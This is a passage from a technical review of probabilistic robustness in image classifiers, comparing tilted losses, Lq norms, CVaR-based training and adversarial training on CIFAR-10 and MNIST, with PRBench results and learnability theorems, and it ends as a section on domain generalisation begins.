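At q = 1, this norm is the mean loss. Increasing q gives more weight to the largest losses, and the norm approaches the maximum loss as q grows, provided the loss varies smoothly with the perturbation. Rice and colleagues think it very likely that people who ask for robustness want something between the mean and the maximum. The norm also makes sense for Gaussian noise, whereas the maximum does not, because Gaussian noise can in principle turn an image into any other image.

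A large q makes the norm hard to estimate. At q = 100, a loss of 2 counts about 10³⁰ times as much as a loss of 1, so nearly the whole average may come from perturbations that random sampling never draws. Rice and colleagues instead use path sampling, which rests on an identity:

log of the norm = the mean of log ℓ, where s is uniform between 0 and q, and z has a density proportional to ℓ^s times the density of Q.

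The identity holds because the derivative of log E[ℓ^s] with respect to s is the mean of log ℓ under the reweighted distribution. Integrating this derivative from s = 0 to s = q and dividing by q gives the log of the norm. In practice, the algorithm raises s from 0 to q in small steps, draws one perturbation at each step and returns the geometric mean of their losses. It draws them by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the loss, as an attack does, but adds enough randomness to sample from the reweighted distribution.

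The researchers compared three networks on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03 in each pixel value.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| On random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Training on random perturbations gives the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and adversarial training gives the lowest from q = 100 upwards, so the choice between them depends on q. The results also depend on the estimator. With the same number of network evaluations, plain sampling estimated the ordinary network's norm at q = 100 as 1.15 instead of 2.72.

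Even at q = 1,000, the norm of the ordinary network's loss is far below the worst case. For a single image with a norm of 4.99, Markov's inequality implies that a loss of 18.14 or more has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Probabilities this small are possible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a box with sides two-thirds as long as those of the full set of perturbations contains only about 10⁻⁵⁴¹ of its volume.

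Rice and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST to minimise the norm. With q = 1,000, the loss under attack was 1.65 using path sampling and 3.49 using plain sampling. Adversarial training achieved a lower loss of 0.27. Training on CIFAR-10 was difficult because it required so many samples, and the researchers left open how best to estimate the norm during training.

### Tilted losses and quantiles

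Another option is to tilt the loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, apply the tilt across training examples, as in their earlier work on fairness. Robey and colleagues write the same formula for the perturbations of one image. With τ for the tilt, it is

(1/τ) × log E[e^(τℓ(f(x + z), y))], where z follows Q.

The tilted loss moves from the mean towards the maximum as the tilt τ rises. Li and colleagues prove that, for a class of well-behaved losses, its greatest curvature eventually grows in proportion to τ, which requires a training algorithm to take smaller steps. Robey and colleagues say that the gradients become unstable at large tilts when the model is a neural network.

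Their own proposal, probabilistically robust learning, starts from the maximum. For one image, the largest loss is the smallest t such that ℓ(f(x + z), y) ≤ t for every z in Z. If the bound only has to hold for a share 1 − ε of the perturbations, the objective becomes

minimise over f: the mean over examples (x, y) of [the smallest t with Pr[ℓ(f(x + z), y) ≤ t] ≥ 1 − ε].

The expression in brackets is the (1 − ε)-quantile of the image's loss, so each image has its own threshold. With a 0–1 loss, the quantile is 0 if at most a fraction ε of perturbations cause errors and 1 otherwise. Training then minimises the share of images for which more than a fraction ε of perturbations cause errors.

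The three parameters mean different things. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.1 on most perturbations of an image and 5 on the rest.

| Objective | Loss of 5 on 1% of perturbations | Loss of 5 on 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Lq norm, q = 10 | 3.15 | 1.99 |
| Lq norm, q = 100 | 4.77 | 4.56 |
| Tilted loss, τ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Tilted loss, τ = 10 | 4.54 | 4.08 |
| 95% quantile | 0.10 | 0.10 |
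| 95% CVaR | 1.08 | 0.11 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |

The quantile excludes the bad perturbations in both columns because they make up less than 5% of the total. The norm and the tilted loss include every perturbation, so their values depend on both how bad the losses are and how rare they are. Robey and colleagues therefore object that q and τ have no clear relationship to robustness, which makes them hard to choose.

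The objection is fair but slightly overstated, because both objectives bound the quantile. By Markov's inequality, the (1 − ε)-quantile is at most the norm divided by ε^(1/q), and at most the tilted loss plus log(1/ε)/τ. For ε = 1%, the first bound is 1.58 times the norm at q = 10 and 1.05 times the norm at q = 100. A developer could use these bounds to check a requirement about 99% of perturbations, but a network that meets the requirement might still fail the check.

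### How the algorithm works

For training, Robey and colleagues replace the quantile with CVaR, here the mean loss over the worst share ε of perturbations. For each image, they minimise over t

t + E[(ℓ(f(x + z), y) − t)₊] / ε.

(At one point they identify their objective with the ε-quantile. Their definition gives the (1 − ε)-quantile, and they train on CVaR at level 1 − ε, as here.)

The algorithm works through the training images in small batches:

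1. Give each image in the batch a threshold t.
2. Draw 20 random perturbations of each image and compute the losses.
3. Find the share of the 20 losses that are at or above t, and lower t by η × (1 − share/ε), where η is the step size. This raises t if the share is greater than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new perturbations. The researchers found little benefit in more than ten rounds.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the average of (ℓ − t)₊/ε. Only perturbations with losses above the threshold affect this step.

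Finding the threshold t is a convex problem for any network, unlike finding the worst perturbation. But 20 draws give little information about a 1% tail, since they have an 82% chance of missing it. The researchers used a step size of 1, so at ε = 1% the threshold falls by 1 when none of the 20 losses reaches it and rises by 4 when one does. These swings are large for a loss that is usually well below 5.

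This may explain why, oddly, larger values of ε in training tended to make networks more robust to 99% of perturbations. Robey and colleagues chose ε by trying values from 0.01 to 4, and they suggest that training was unstable when ε was small. But a value above 1 cannot be a share of perturbations. With such a value, step 3 always lowers the threshold, and once the threshold is below every loss, step 5 reduces the mean loss over all the perturbations. The method is then training on random noise, with 20 noisy copies of each image. The ε in training is therefore best treated as a setting to tune, separate from the failure level in the test.

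The researchers also describe the method as requiring considerably less computation than adversarial training. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that one pass through CIFAR-10 took 28 seconds with ordinary training and 288 seconds with adversarial training on projected gradient attacks. Whether probabilistically robust learning saves time depends on its settings. Ten rounds of 20 perturbations require 200 evaluations of the network for each image before the weights change, whereas a ten-step attack requires ten evaluations, each followed by a gradient calculation that takes perhaps twice as much computation as the evaluation. With one round, probabilistically robust learning could well be faster.

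### Spherical caps

Robey and colleagues support the method with a theorem about two classes of data, each normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. The classifier is linear, so its boundary is flat, and the perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around each input.

Let D be the distance from a correctly classified input to the boundary. If D is less than r, the boundary cuts through the ball, and the perturbations that cause errors fill the spherical cap on the far side. Resisting every perturbation requires D ≥ r, so that there is no cap. Resisting a share 1 − ε of them requires only that the cap contain at most a share ε of the ball's volume.

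In two dimensions this makes little difference, because the boundary must still be 0.93r away for the cap to contain 1% of the disc. In 100 dimensions 0.23r is enough, and in 3,072 dimensions 0.042r. When there are many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, but a random point on the surface is unlikely to lie far in any one direction. Its component towards the boundary is roughly normal with standard deviation r/√d, so the required distance is about

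r × Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) / √d.

For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, protecting against 99% of the perturbations in the ball thus requires about 4% of the margin needed to protect against all of them. The table shows the resulting accuracy when r = 1, the two classes are equally common, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean at distance 2 from the boundary.

| Perturbations to resist | Margin needed | Inputs classified correctly with this margin |
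|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.7% |
| 99% | 0.042 | 97.5% |
| All but one in a million | 0.086 | 97.2% |
| All but one in a billion | 0.108 | 97.1% |
| All | 1 | 84.1% |

By the theorem, for any fixed ε above zero, the gap between the first row and the relaxed rows shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while the gap for full protection does not shrink. Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression and call the effect a blessing of high dimensions.

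Resisting most perturbations is easy in high dimensions because it requires only a small margin. An input with a margin of exactly 0.042 resists 99% of perturbations, but an adversary who knows the right direction can cause an error with a perturbation one twenty-fourth of the maximum allowed length. Ford and colleagues had found the same ratio for Gaussian noise.

The example also illustrates poorly how adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. When the two classes are equally common, the same boundary is best for every row of the table, so full protection would not reduce that accuracy. The best boundaries differ only when one class is more common. If one class made up 10% of the data, the best boundary for full protection would lower accuracy on unaltered inputs from 98.8% to 98.1%.

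### Fewer examples, for some classes

Relaxing the requirement can also reduce the number of training examples needed, at least for some classes of models. Robey and colleagues prove this by adapting the construction from Montasser and colleagues. For every ε₀ below one half, they build a class that needs fewer examples to learn at failure levels from ε₀ to 1 − ε₀ than at zero.

For ε₀ = 1%, the class is built around eight inputs, far apart, whose correct label is 1. It contains 256 models, one for each subset of these inputs. Each model outputs 1 everywhere except in a small region near each input in its subset, and each region contains at most 0.125% of that input's perturbations. If these regions count as failures, every subset has a model that fails on exactly those inputs, so the class has a VC dimension of 8. If the failure level is 1%, the regions are too small to count, so no model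 fails on any of the eight inputs and the VC dimension falls to 1.

The number of examples required grows in proportion to the VC dimension, apart from a term for the confidence. Robey and colleagues describe the possible reduction in examples as exponential, but in this construction the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε₀, reaching 21 for a failure level of one in a million. The theorem also requires a new class for each ε₀, and it gives no reason to expect the same reduction for neural networks. The relaxed problem is easy here because all 256 models count as equally good under it, including those with errors near every input.

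### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments used uniform perturbations of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. Robey and colleagues used different methods to train networks of the same design, then tested each network on unaltered images, under a projected gradient attack, and on 100 random perturbations of every image. In the strictest version of the random test, the network succeeded on an image if it classified at least 99 of the 100 perturbed versions correctly.

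| Training | Unaltered images | Right on at least 99% of sampled perturbations | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On random perturbations | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 76.46% | 8.93% |
| Lq norm | 85.07% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
| On projected gradient attacks | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

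DALE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, draws its training perturbations at random but favours damaging ones. It was the best rival method on the 99% test, where probabilistically robust learning beat it by 5.65 percentage points. The paper claims an improvement of more than six points over every rival, which its table does not quite support. The new method also kept almost all of the accuracy of ordinary training on unaltered images.

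Much of probabilistically robust learning's lead over adversarial training comes from its higher accuracy on unperturbed images. Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough measure of how often each network stays correct under random noise on the images it originally classified correctly. The ratio is 98% for the network trained on projected gradient attacks, 94% for probabilistically robust learning and 84% for ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's predictions change least under noise, but it misclassifies more images before any noise is added.

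A hundred draws are too few to certify any single image, since one with a true error rate of 2% would pass the 99% test about 40% of the time. Averages over the whole test set are still a reasonable way to compare methods.

### What 0.71% means

The network trained with probabilistically robust learning classified 0.71% of images correctly under attack, slightly fewer than the ordinary network. At least 8,784 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images therefore passed the 99% test but had a harmful perturbation that a standard attack could find. A stronger attack might find more such images. The method gives essentially no protection against someone who chooses the perturbation.

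This is not surprising, given the geometry. For a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of equal size, resisting 99% of uniformly random changes to the pixels takes only 2.4% of the margin needed to resist the worst change. The most damaging of 20 random perturbations moves such a classifier's score about 2% as far as the worst possible perturbation, and the most damaging of a million moves it about 5% as far, so random sampling probably cannot easily train a network against attacks. Robey and colleagues did find that lowering ε in training traded some accuracy on unaltered images for accuracy under attack.

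They answer the charge of weakness by repeating their original argument for relaxing robustness, that a few rare perturbations account for a disproportionate share of its drawbacks. They cite research suggesting that adversarial examples lie in regions of very small volume. Adversarial training gives those regions as much weight as any others, so they think it overcompensates for rare events. The CIFAR-10 results fit this account, since the method that could ignore rare perturbations was 9.4 points more accurate on unaltered images than training on projected gradient attacks.

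But "rare" here means rare under the uniform distribution, and an attacker has no reason to choose perturbations at random from that distribution. Resisting rare perturbations also does not always require a large trade-off. In the MNIST experiments, perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Unaltered images | Right on at least 99% of sampled perturbations | Under attack |
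|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.37% | 96.66% | 0.01% |
| On projected gradient attacks | 99.16% | 98.34% | 94.45% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 99.32% | 98.54% | 26.03% |

Compared with training on projected gradient attacks, probabilistically robust learning gains 0.16 points on unaltered images and 0.20 points on the 99% test, but loses 68 points under attack. A developer would therefore need a strong reason to prefer the relaxed objective, even if an attack seemed unlikely.

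## Tests of probabilistic robustness, 2022 to 2026

Robey and colleagues proved that some classes of models can be learned from fewer examples if a small share of perturbations may cause errors. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* proves that this relaxation does not help with some other classes. For every allowed share below 100%, there is a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learning rule, which must return a model from the class, can learn under the relaxed loss. This holds even when the perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball around each input.

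The proof adapts the construction by Montasser and colleagues. In the small version with 300 inputs, each model was wrong at a single point near each of its 100 weak inputs. A failure level of 1% allows an error at a single point, so the proof widens each of these points into its own tiny region. It also makes every model wrong on a common region that contains exactly 1% of the perturbations of each input. The common region brings the failure rate to 1% at all 300 inputs, and the tiny regions push it above 1% at the weak ones. The VC dimension stays at 1 or below because no two models share a tiny region. A learner with 100 examples again cannot tell which of the unseen inputs are weak.

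### Losses without a jump

The difficulty comes from a jump in the loss. If p is the share of an image's perturbations that cause errors, the relaxed loss goes from 0 to 1 as soon as p exceeds ε. The paper's positive result covers losses that change gradually with p, such as

min(p/ε, 1),

which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as p rises from 0 to ε. For any loss with a limited slope, choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the sample is enough to learn every class with a finite VC dimension.

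This example is the CVaR of the 0–1 loss at level 1 − ε, because errors on a share p of perturbations make up a fraction p/ε of the worst share ε. By this theorem, CVaR has a guarantee for proper learning that the quantile lacks. CVaR is also easier to minimise.

The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a class can fit random labels. Averaging a model's answers over perturbations gives a complexity no higher than the average complexity on perturbed inputs, which the VC dimension limits. Applying a function with slope at most L then multiplies the complexity by at most L, so the number of examples required grows roughly with L². For CVaR the slope is proportional to 1/ε, so lowering ε from 1% to 0.1% raises the bound on that number about a hundredfold.

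The guarantee is relative to the best model in the class, which may be poor. In the construction above, the common region alone gives every model a CVaR of 1 at every input, so the learner meets the guarantee with any model it chooses, even one that is not useful.

Another solution is to compare the learner with the best model under a stricter standard. For example, the learned model may fail on up to 1% of perturbations, while the model it is compared with may fail on only 0.5%. A loss that rises from 0 at a 0.5% failure rate to 1 at a 1% failure rate lies between the two relaxed losses and has a limited slope, which makes proper learning possible again. The comparison can also be with the best model under the worst-case standard. A learner that minimises the worst-case loss on its sample then achieves probabilistic robustness under any fixed distribution of perturbations, without knowing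 the distribution.

This last theorem suggests that adversarial training should improve probabilistic robustness too. But the theorem assumes that the learner can find the worst perturbations exactly, and its guarantee is weak if even the best model has a high worst-case risk.

### The shape of the decision boundary

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues observed in *It Begins with a Boundary* (2023) that the relaxed loss can also ignore ordinary mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets an image wrong but gets nearly all perturbations of it right. Under a uniform distribution over perturbations, the unaltered image has probability zero, so the relaxed loss is 0. A classifier could therefore get every unaltered training image wrong and still have a relaxed loss of 0.

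Their correction counts an image as a failure if the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong or if more than a share ε of perturbations cause errors. The corrected risk is then a sum:

ordinary error rate + share of images that are right when unaltered but wrong on more than ε of their perturbations.

Bungert and colleagues call the second term a probabilistic perimeter because it depends on images near the decision boundary. As the perturbations shrink, the ratio of this term to their size approaches the length of the boundary, with more weight where data are dense. Training therefore favours short boundaries that avoid dense regions.

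The risk in adversarial training has the same form, but its second term counts every correctly classified image within the full perturbation radius r of the boundary. With a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions and a failure level of 1%, the relaxed version counts only those within 0.042r of it.

A best classifier may not exist, because a sequence of classifiers can keep improving yet have a limit that is not a classifier. Bungert and colleagues prove that a best yes-or-no classifier exists for losses such as min(p/ε, 1), whatever the data distribution. They do not prove this for the loss with a jump.

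In their example of the obstacle, two images with opposite labels have overlapping balls of perturbations, and ε is 0.9 times the overlap's share of a ball. Any classifier that gives each label between 40% and 60% of the overlap has zero loss, including one that divides it into thin stripes. As the stripes become thinner, they approach an even grey, which is not a yes-or-no answer. Rounding the grey to one label gives that label the whole overlap, and the other image then fails. Good classifiers exist in this example, but the usual method of proof cannot show that they do. If classifiers may return probabilities, as neural networks do, solutions also exist for the loss with a jump.

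The overlap also limits any classifier's accuracy. Any label given to a point in the overlap is wrong for one of the two images, so the misclassified shares of the two balls add up to at least the overlap's share of one ball. Both images can meet the probabilistic requirement only if the overlap's share is at most 2ε. This is a much weaker limit than the one on worst-case robustness. In 3,072 dimensions, with a failure level ε of 1%, the images need to be only 0.084r apart, compared with 2r for worst-case robustness.

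Robey and colleagues presented their method as a bridge between ordinary and adversarial training. Bungert and colleagues confirm that the lowest achievable risk of the CVaR version approaches that of adversarial training as ε approaches zero. However, no value of ε turns the original objective into ordinary training. At ε = 1, it is the average error under random noise. The corrected objective does approach ordinary training if ε in min(p/ε, 1) grows without limit, because the second term then disappears.

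### Newer training methods

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, found only four studies that set out to train networks for probabilistic robustness. One trained on random noise and another was the CVaR method of 2022. A third, from 2024, replaced CVaR with entropic value at risk (EVaR), which at level 1 − ε is

minimum over τ > 0 of { (1/τ) × log E[e^(τℓ)] + log(1/ε)/τ },

where ℓ is the loss on a random perturbation. The expression in brackets is the upper bound on the quantile that the tilted loss provides, so EVaR chooses the tilt that makes this bound tightest. It also removes the need to set a tilt by hand.

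EVaR is more conservative than CVaR. For a network with a loss of 5 on 1% of perturbations and 0.1 on the rest, the 95% CVaR is 1.08 and the 95% EVaR is 3.86. But training still relies on random draws, and an objective that depends more on rare losses is harder to estimate from a few draws.

The fourth method, AT-PR (2025), adapts adversarial training. It runs a projected gradient attack from several starting points to find several harmful perturbations of each image. It then searches for the decision boundary around each one to find the size of the surrounding region that contains only errors. It trains on the perturbation with the largest such region instead of the one with the highest loss. The reasoning is that removing the largest regions should reduce the total share of harmful perturbations fastest.

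Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from two distributions. One is Gaussian noise around an image, and the other gives more probability to inputs on which the network has a high loss. Adversarial examples occur where the two overlap, so the method is meant to push them apart. It is based on a lower bound on the probability that noise causes no error, expressed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

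The bound is simpler than it looks. When one writes out the divergence, most of its terms cancel, leaving

Pr[no error] ≥ 1 − m/ℓ_min,

where m is the mean loss under the noise and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that any error can have. This is Markov's inequality. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that makes an error gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so ℓ_min is at least log 2, or 0.69. Using that value, a mean loss of 0.1 guarantees only that 86% of perturbations are harmless, and a guarantee of 99% requires a mean loss below 0.007.

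If ℓ_min is treated as fixed, as in the paper, raising the bound means lowering the mean loss under random noise, which is also the objective of training on noise. The new method estimates this mean differently. It draws damaging examples by following the gradient of the loss with some randomness added, then weights each example in proportion to e^(−cℓ), where ℓ is its loss and c is a constant. At c = 1, an example with a loss of 0.1 counts 134 times as much as one with a loss of 5. With enough draws, these weights exactly cancel the bias toward damaging examples.

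With few draws, the weights do not recover the average loss over the noise. The weights in a batch must add up to one, so if every example in it has a loss near 5, the weighted average is also near 5, even if most noise is harmless. In practice the method can therefore behave much like adversarial training with less emphasis on the most extreme examples. Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and that the same weights could also improve standard adversarial training. Because the exact objectives are identical, any advantage over training on the same noise must come from the approximation.

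### PRBench

PRBench compares 13 training methods on the same set of tests. It covers 229 models, seven image datasets and ten network architectures, from a network with 1.1 million parameters to a transformer with 307 million. The datasets range from handwritten digits to a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

PRBench has two measures of probabilistic robustness, both based on 100 random perturbations of each test image. One is the average share of perturbations on which the network stays correct. The other is the share of images for which the network is correct on at least a set percentage of perturbations, such as 99%. Both measures include only images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation, whereas accuracy under attack counts all images. The benchmark also records training time and generalisation error, the difference between results on training and test images.

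The table gives its results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The attack column uses AutoAttack, a standard group of strong attacks, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Asterisks mark the columns that exclude images the network misclassifies even before they are altered.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Right on at least 99% of noise up to 8/255* | Average under noise up to 0.12* | Seconds per pass through the data |
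|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 68.27% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 95.46% | 160 |
| Projected gradient attacks | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 94.85% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 98.22% | 94.55% | 25 |
| MART | 82.26% | 46.94% | 98.04% | 93.93% | 22 |
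| ALP | 73.98% | 48.41% | 97.85% | 93.24% | 36 |
| CLP | 81.47% | 49.05% | 97.88% | 94.54% | 36 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 94.72% | 27 |

The last five rows are variants of adversarial training. TRADES, MART, ALP and CLP add a penalty when the network's predictions differ between an image and its attacked copy. KL-PGD, which Zhang and colleagues introduced for comparison, looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction most and then trains on it with the usual loss.

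By these measures, every form of adversarial training beats noise training and CVaR on both kinds of robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest that training methods designed specifically for it may have little practical use. CVaR also took twice as long as training on projected gradient attacks, although Robey and colleagues had described it as needing less computation.

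The network trained with CVaR was 41.79% accurate under a ten-step projected gradient attack but 0% accurate under AutoAttack. Training had probably made the loss hard for the simpler attack to follow without making the network robust, as had happened with several earlier failed defences.

Noise training and CVaR have lower generalisation error than training with projected gradient attacks. Under noise of up to 8/255, average accuracy was higher on training images than on test images by 4.83 points with noise training, 3.90 with CVaR and 11.40 with projected gradient attacks. These gaps must include mistakes on unaltered images, because the network trained with projected gradient attacks scores 99.63% on the test images it first classifies correctly, and adding 11.40 points to that would give more than 100%. The gaps therefore largely reflect how well each network classifies new images without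 noise.

Zhang and colleagues support this finding with upper bounds on generalisation error. The bound for adversarial training contains a term that grows with perturbation size, but the bound for CVaR does not, because CVaR is smooth enough. A smaller upper bound does not prove that the error itself is smaller, though the measurements are consistent with the bounds.

### Why the 2022 results looked different

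In the 2022 table for CIFAR-10, probabilistically robust learning beat adversarial training on the 99% test by more than six points. PRBench reports that adversarial training led by more than five points. Both studies used a maximum pixel change of 8/255, a uniform distribution and the same number of random draws. They differ in whether they count errors on unaltered images.

One can convert between the two measures. Multiplying a PRBench score by the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under at least 99% of perturbations. This share equals one minus the corrected risk of Bungert and colleagues. Dividing a 2022 score by the same accuracy gives an approximate score for the images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered.

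| Training | 2022, all images | PRBench, all images | 2022, first right | PRBench, first right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 89.8% |
| Uniform noise | 79.2% | 89.4% | 84.1% | 94.9% |
| CVaR | 88.6% | 83.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| Projected gradient attacks | 82.3% | 82.2% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

The two studies agree almost exactly on adversarial training. In both, it ranks first among these four methods when the measure includes only images that the network originally classified correctly, but CVaR overtakes it when all images are included. The choice of measure therefore explains most of the apparent contradiction.

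Zhang and colleagues regard the inclusion of misclassified images in the 2022 code as a possible inconsistency, because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. This would be a serious flaw if the code counted such answers as successes, but it appears to have counted them as failures, since every method in the 2022 results scored lower on the 99% test than on unaltered images. If those images are left out, a network that classified only the ten easiest images correctly could score 100%. The result for all images is therefore more useful to someone who wants correct answers under noise.

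CVaR is still five points worse in PRBench than in 2022, and noise training is ten points better, so noise training, the simplest method, now leads on all images. Ordinary training also improved by six points, which suggests that the studies trained their networks differently. The two CVaR networks clearly differ, since the 2022 network was more accurate on unaltered images and had almost no accuracy under a projected gradient attack. Robey and colleagues found that lowering ε in training reduced accuracy on unaltered images and raised it under attack, so a different ε may explain part of the difference between the two networks.

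The comparison also depends on the amount of noise. Across all images, under noise of up to 0.08, the network trained on uniform noise is right about 86% of the time and the one trained on projected gradient attacks 82%. At 0.12, almost four times the size used in training, accuracy falls to 66% for the first network and 80% for the second. Adversarial training thus protects better against noise that is stronger than expected.

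Training on projected gradient attacks is also less sensitive to the type of noise. Under Gaussian noise at the 0.12 setting, the network trained on uniform noise correctly classified 49% of perturbed versions of the images it had originally classified correctly. Training on Gaussian noise raised this to 70%, and training on projected gradient attacks raised it to 92%. This fits the theorem that a worst-case learner does not have to be given the noise distribution.

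Larger networks reduce this advantage. With a pre-trained transformer of 86 million parameters, noise training gives about 86% accuracy over all images at 0.12, slightly more than the 85% from projected gradient attacks. At 8/255, it leads by almost nine points on the 99% test. At 0.12, KL-PGD is slightly ahead of noise training, with 87%. So the case against separate training methods is strongest for small networks and unexpectedly strong noise, and weak when the noise is mild and well understood.

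### Noise or an attacker

The main objection to probabilistic robustness is that attackers do not choose perturbations at random. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* describes the opponent in the relaxed problem as a "lazy adversary", who selects a set of perturbations and a distribution but draws from it blindly. Noise training and CVaR protect against this opponent, but PRBench found that neither gave any protection against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

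An adversary can find errors by repeatedly sampling random perturbations. If 1% of an image's perturbations cause errors, 69 independent draws give a 50% chance of finding one, and 459 draws give a 99% chance. The 99% test therefore provides little assurance for a system that accepts unlimited inputs from strangers, even if they know nothing about the network.

The usual reply is that many systems face noise but no attacker. A camera that sorts parts in a locked factory is one example, and adversarial training would make it less accurate. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 8/255, the network trained on noise makes errors at most about 7% of the time, compared with about 16% for the one trained on projected gradient attacks.

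This reply is sound, but a failure level of 1% may still be too high. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, each with fresh noise, a network that fails on 1% of them would make an error about every three seconds. A safety-critical system needs a much lower rate, and 100 draws per image are too few to distinguish one failure in a thousand from one in a billion. Multilevel splitting can estimate such rates, but it does not improve the network.

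The distribution must also resemble the conditions of use. PRBench tests uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, none of which resembles fog or a dirty lens. Adversarial training lowered accuracy in an earlier contrast test by Ford and colleagues, so a good result under pixel noise is poor evidence of robustness to weather, whichever method produced it.

Many systems face both noise and attackers. Suppose some inputs come from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack and the rest contain uniform noise of up to 8/255. The network trained on noise is wrong on every attacked image, and the one trained on projected gradient attacks is wrong on 54% of them. Given the error rates above, the noise-trained network makes fewer mistakes overall if attacked images make up less than about 17% of inputs. The threshold is about 12% when the comparison is with KL-PGD, which is more accurate on unaltered images.

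That calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the first break-even point falls from 17% to about 0.2%. The share of attacks can also change after deployment, because attackers are more likely to target a system they know is easy to fool. A developer who expects attacks has good reason to choose adversarial training, but the resulting classifier would still fail on more than half of the attacked images.

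## Generalising to most new domains, from 2021

Noise added to pixels is a poor model of what happens when a hospital buys a new scanner or an ecologist moves a camera to another forest. Such changes affect a whole source of data at once, and they can alter both the inputs and the way the inputs relate to the labels. Domain generalisation is the problem of training on several sources, or domains, so that the model also works in others that contributed no data. (In the easier problem of domain adaptation, the learner also has unlabelled data from the new domain.)

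No method can succeed in every conceivable domain, because a new domain might have the same inputs as a known one but the opposite labels. Any yes-or-no classifier's error rates in the two domains add up to 100%, so the larger is at least 50%. If the set of allowed domains contains such a pair, tossing a coin achieves the lowest possible worst-case error rate, and no amount of training data can reduce it.

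Researchers have therefore usually restricted how domains may differ. Under covariate shift, for example, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its correct label. A chapter of Robey's thesis presents a method of this kind, which learns a model of how inputs change from one domain to another. Eastwood and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what causes the changes.

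They assume instead that the training domains and the new ones are independent draws from one distribution Q, which can be unknown. This assumption does not guarantee success either. If half of all hospitals reversed their labels and nothing in a scan revealed which ones, every classifier would have an error rate of at least 50% in at least half of them. But about half of the training hospitals would also have reversed labels, so the developer would discover the problem before deployment.

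### PAC learning across domains

In 2011, Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott used a distribution over domains, aiming to minimise the average risk. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at a conference in 2021, turned this idea into a version of PAC learning. Its definition is essentially the usual one, except that the error rate is averaged over domains drawn from a distribution Q. The average can be 2% even if the error rate is 20% in one domain out of ten.

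A learner can meet this definition by keeping one example from each domain and discarding the rest. The remaining examples are independent draws from the overall distribution, so ordinary PAC learning applies. But a problem that needs 10,000 examples would then need 10,000 domains. Garg and colleagues therefore look for learners that need only a fixed number of domains for a given confidence and become more accurate with more examples from each.

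They find one for choosing features, under strong assumptions. Some features must determine the label exactly and have the same distribution in every domain, and every other feature must be only weakly correlated with the label in more than 10% of domains. The learner keeps the features that are strongly correlated with the label in every training domain. An unreliable feature is kept after d training domains with probability at most 0.9^d, so the number of domains needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

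Garg and colleagues tested a softer version of this rule on university web pages. The task was to tell staff pages from student pages. They trained classifiers on 711 pages from four computer science departments and tested them on 2,054 pages from 100 other universities. They scored each of 547 words by its correlation with the label, minus twice the standard deviation of that correlation across the four universities. One of the most predictive words was "19", because the files recorded download times and someone had downloaded some universities' student pages at 7 pm. Under the rule, this word counted as unreliable. Classifiers that used the steadier words generally made fewer errors than those that used the words most correlated with the label overall.

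With four universities, there is only a 34% chance of exposing a word that is unreliable in 10% of universities. If all 547 words were that unreliable, it could take 89 universities to expose every one with 95% confidence.

### Minimising a quantile of the risks

Eastwood and colleagues minimise the α-quantile of the risk over domains instead of its average. They call this quantile risk minimisation, and their algorithm for it repeats four steps:

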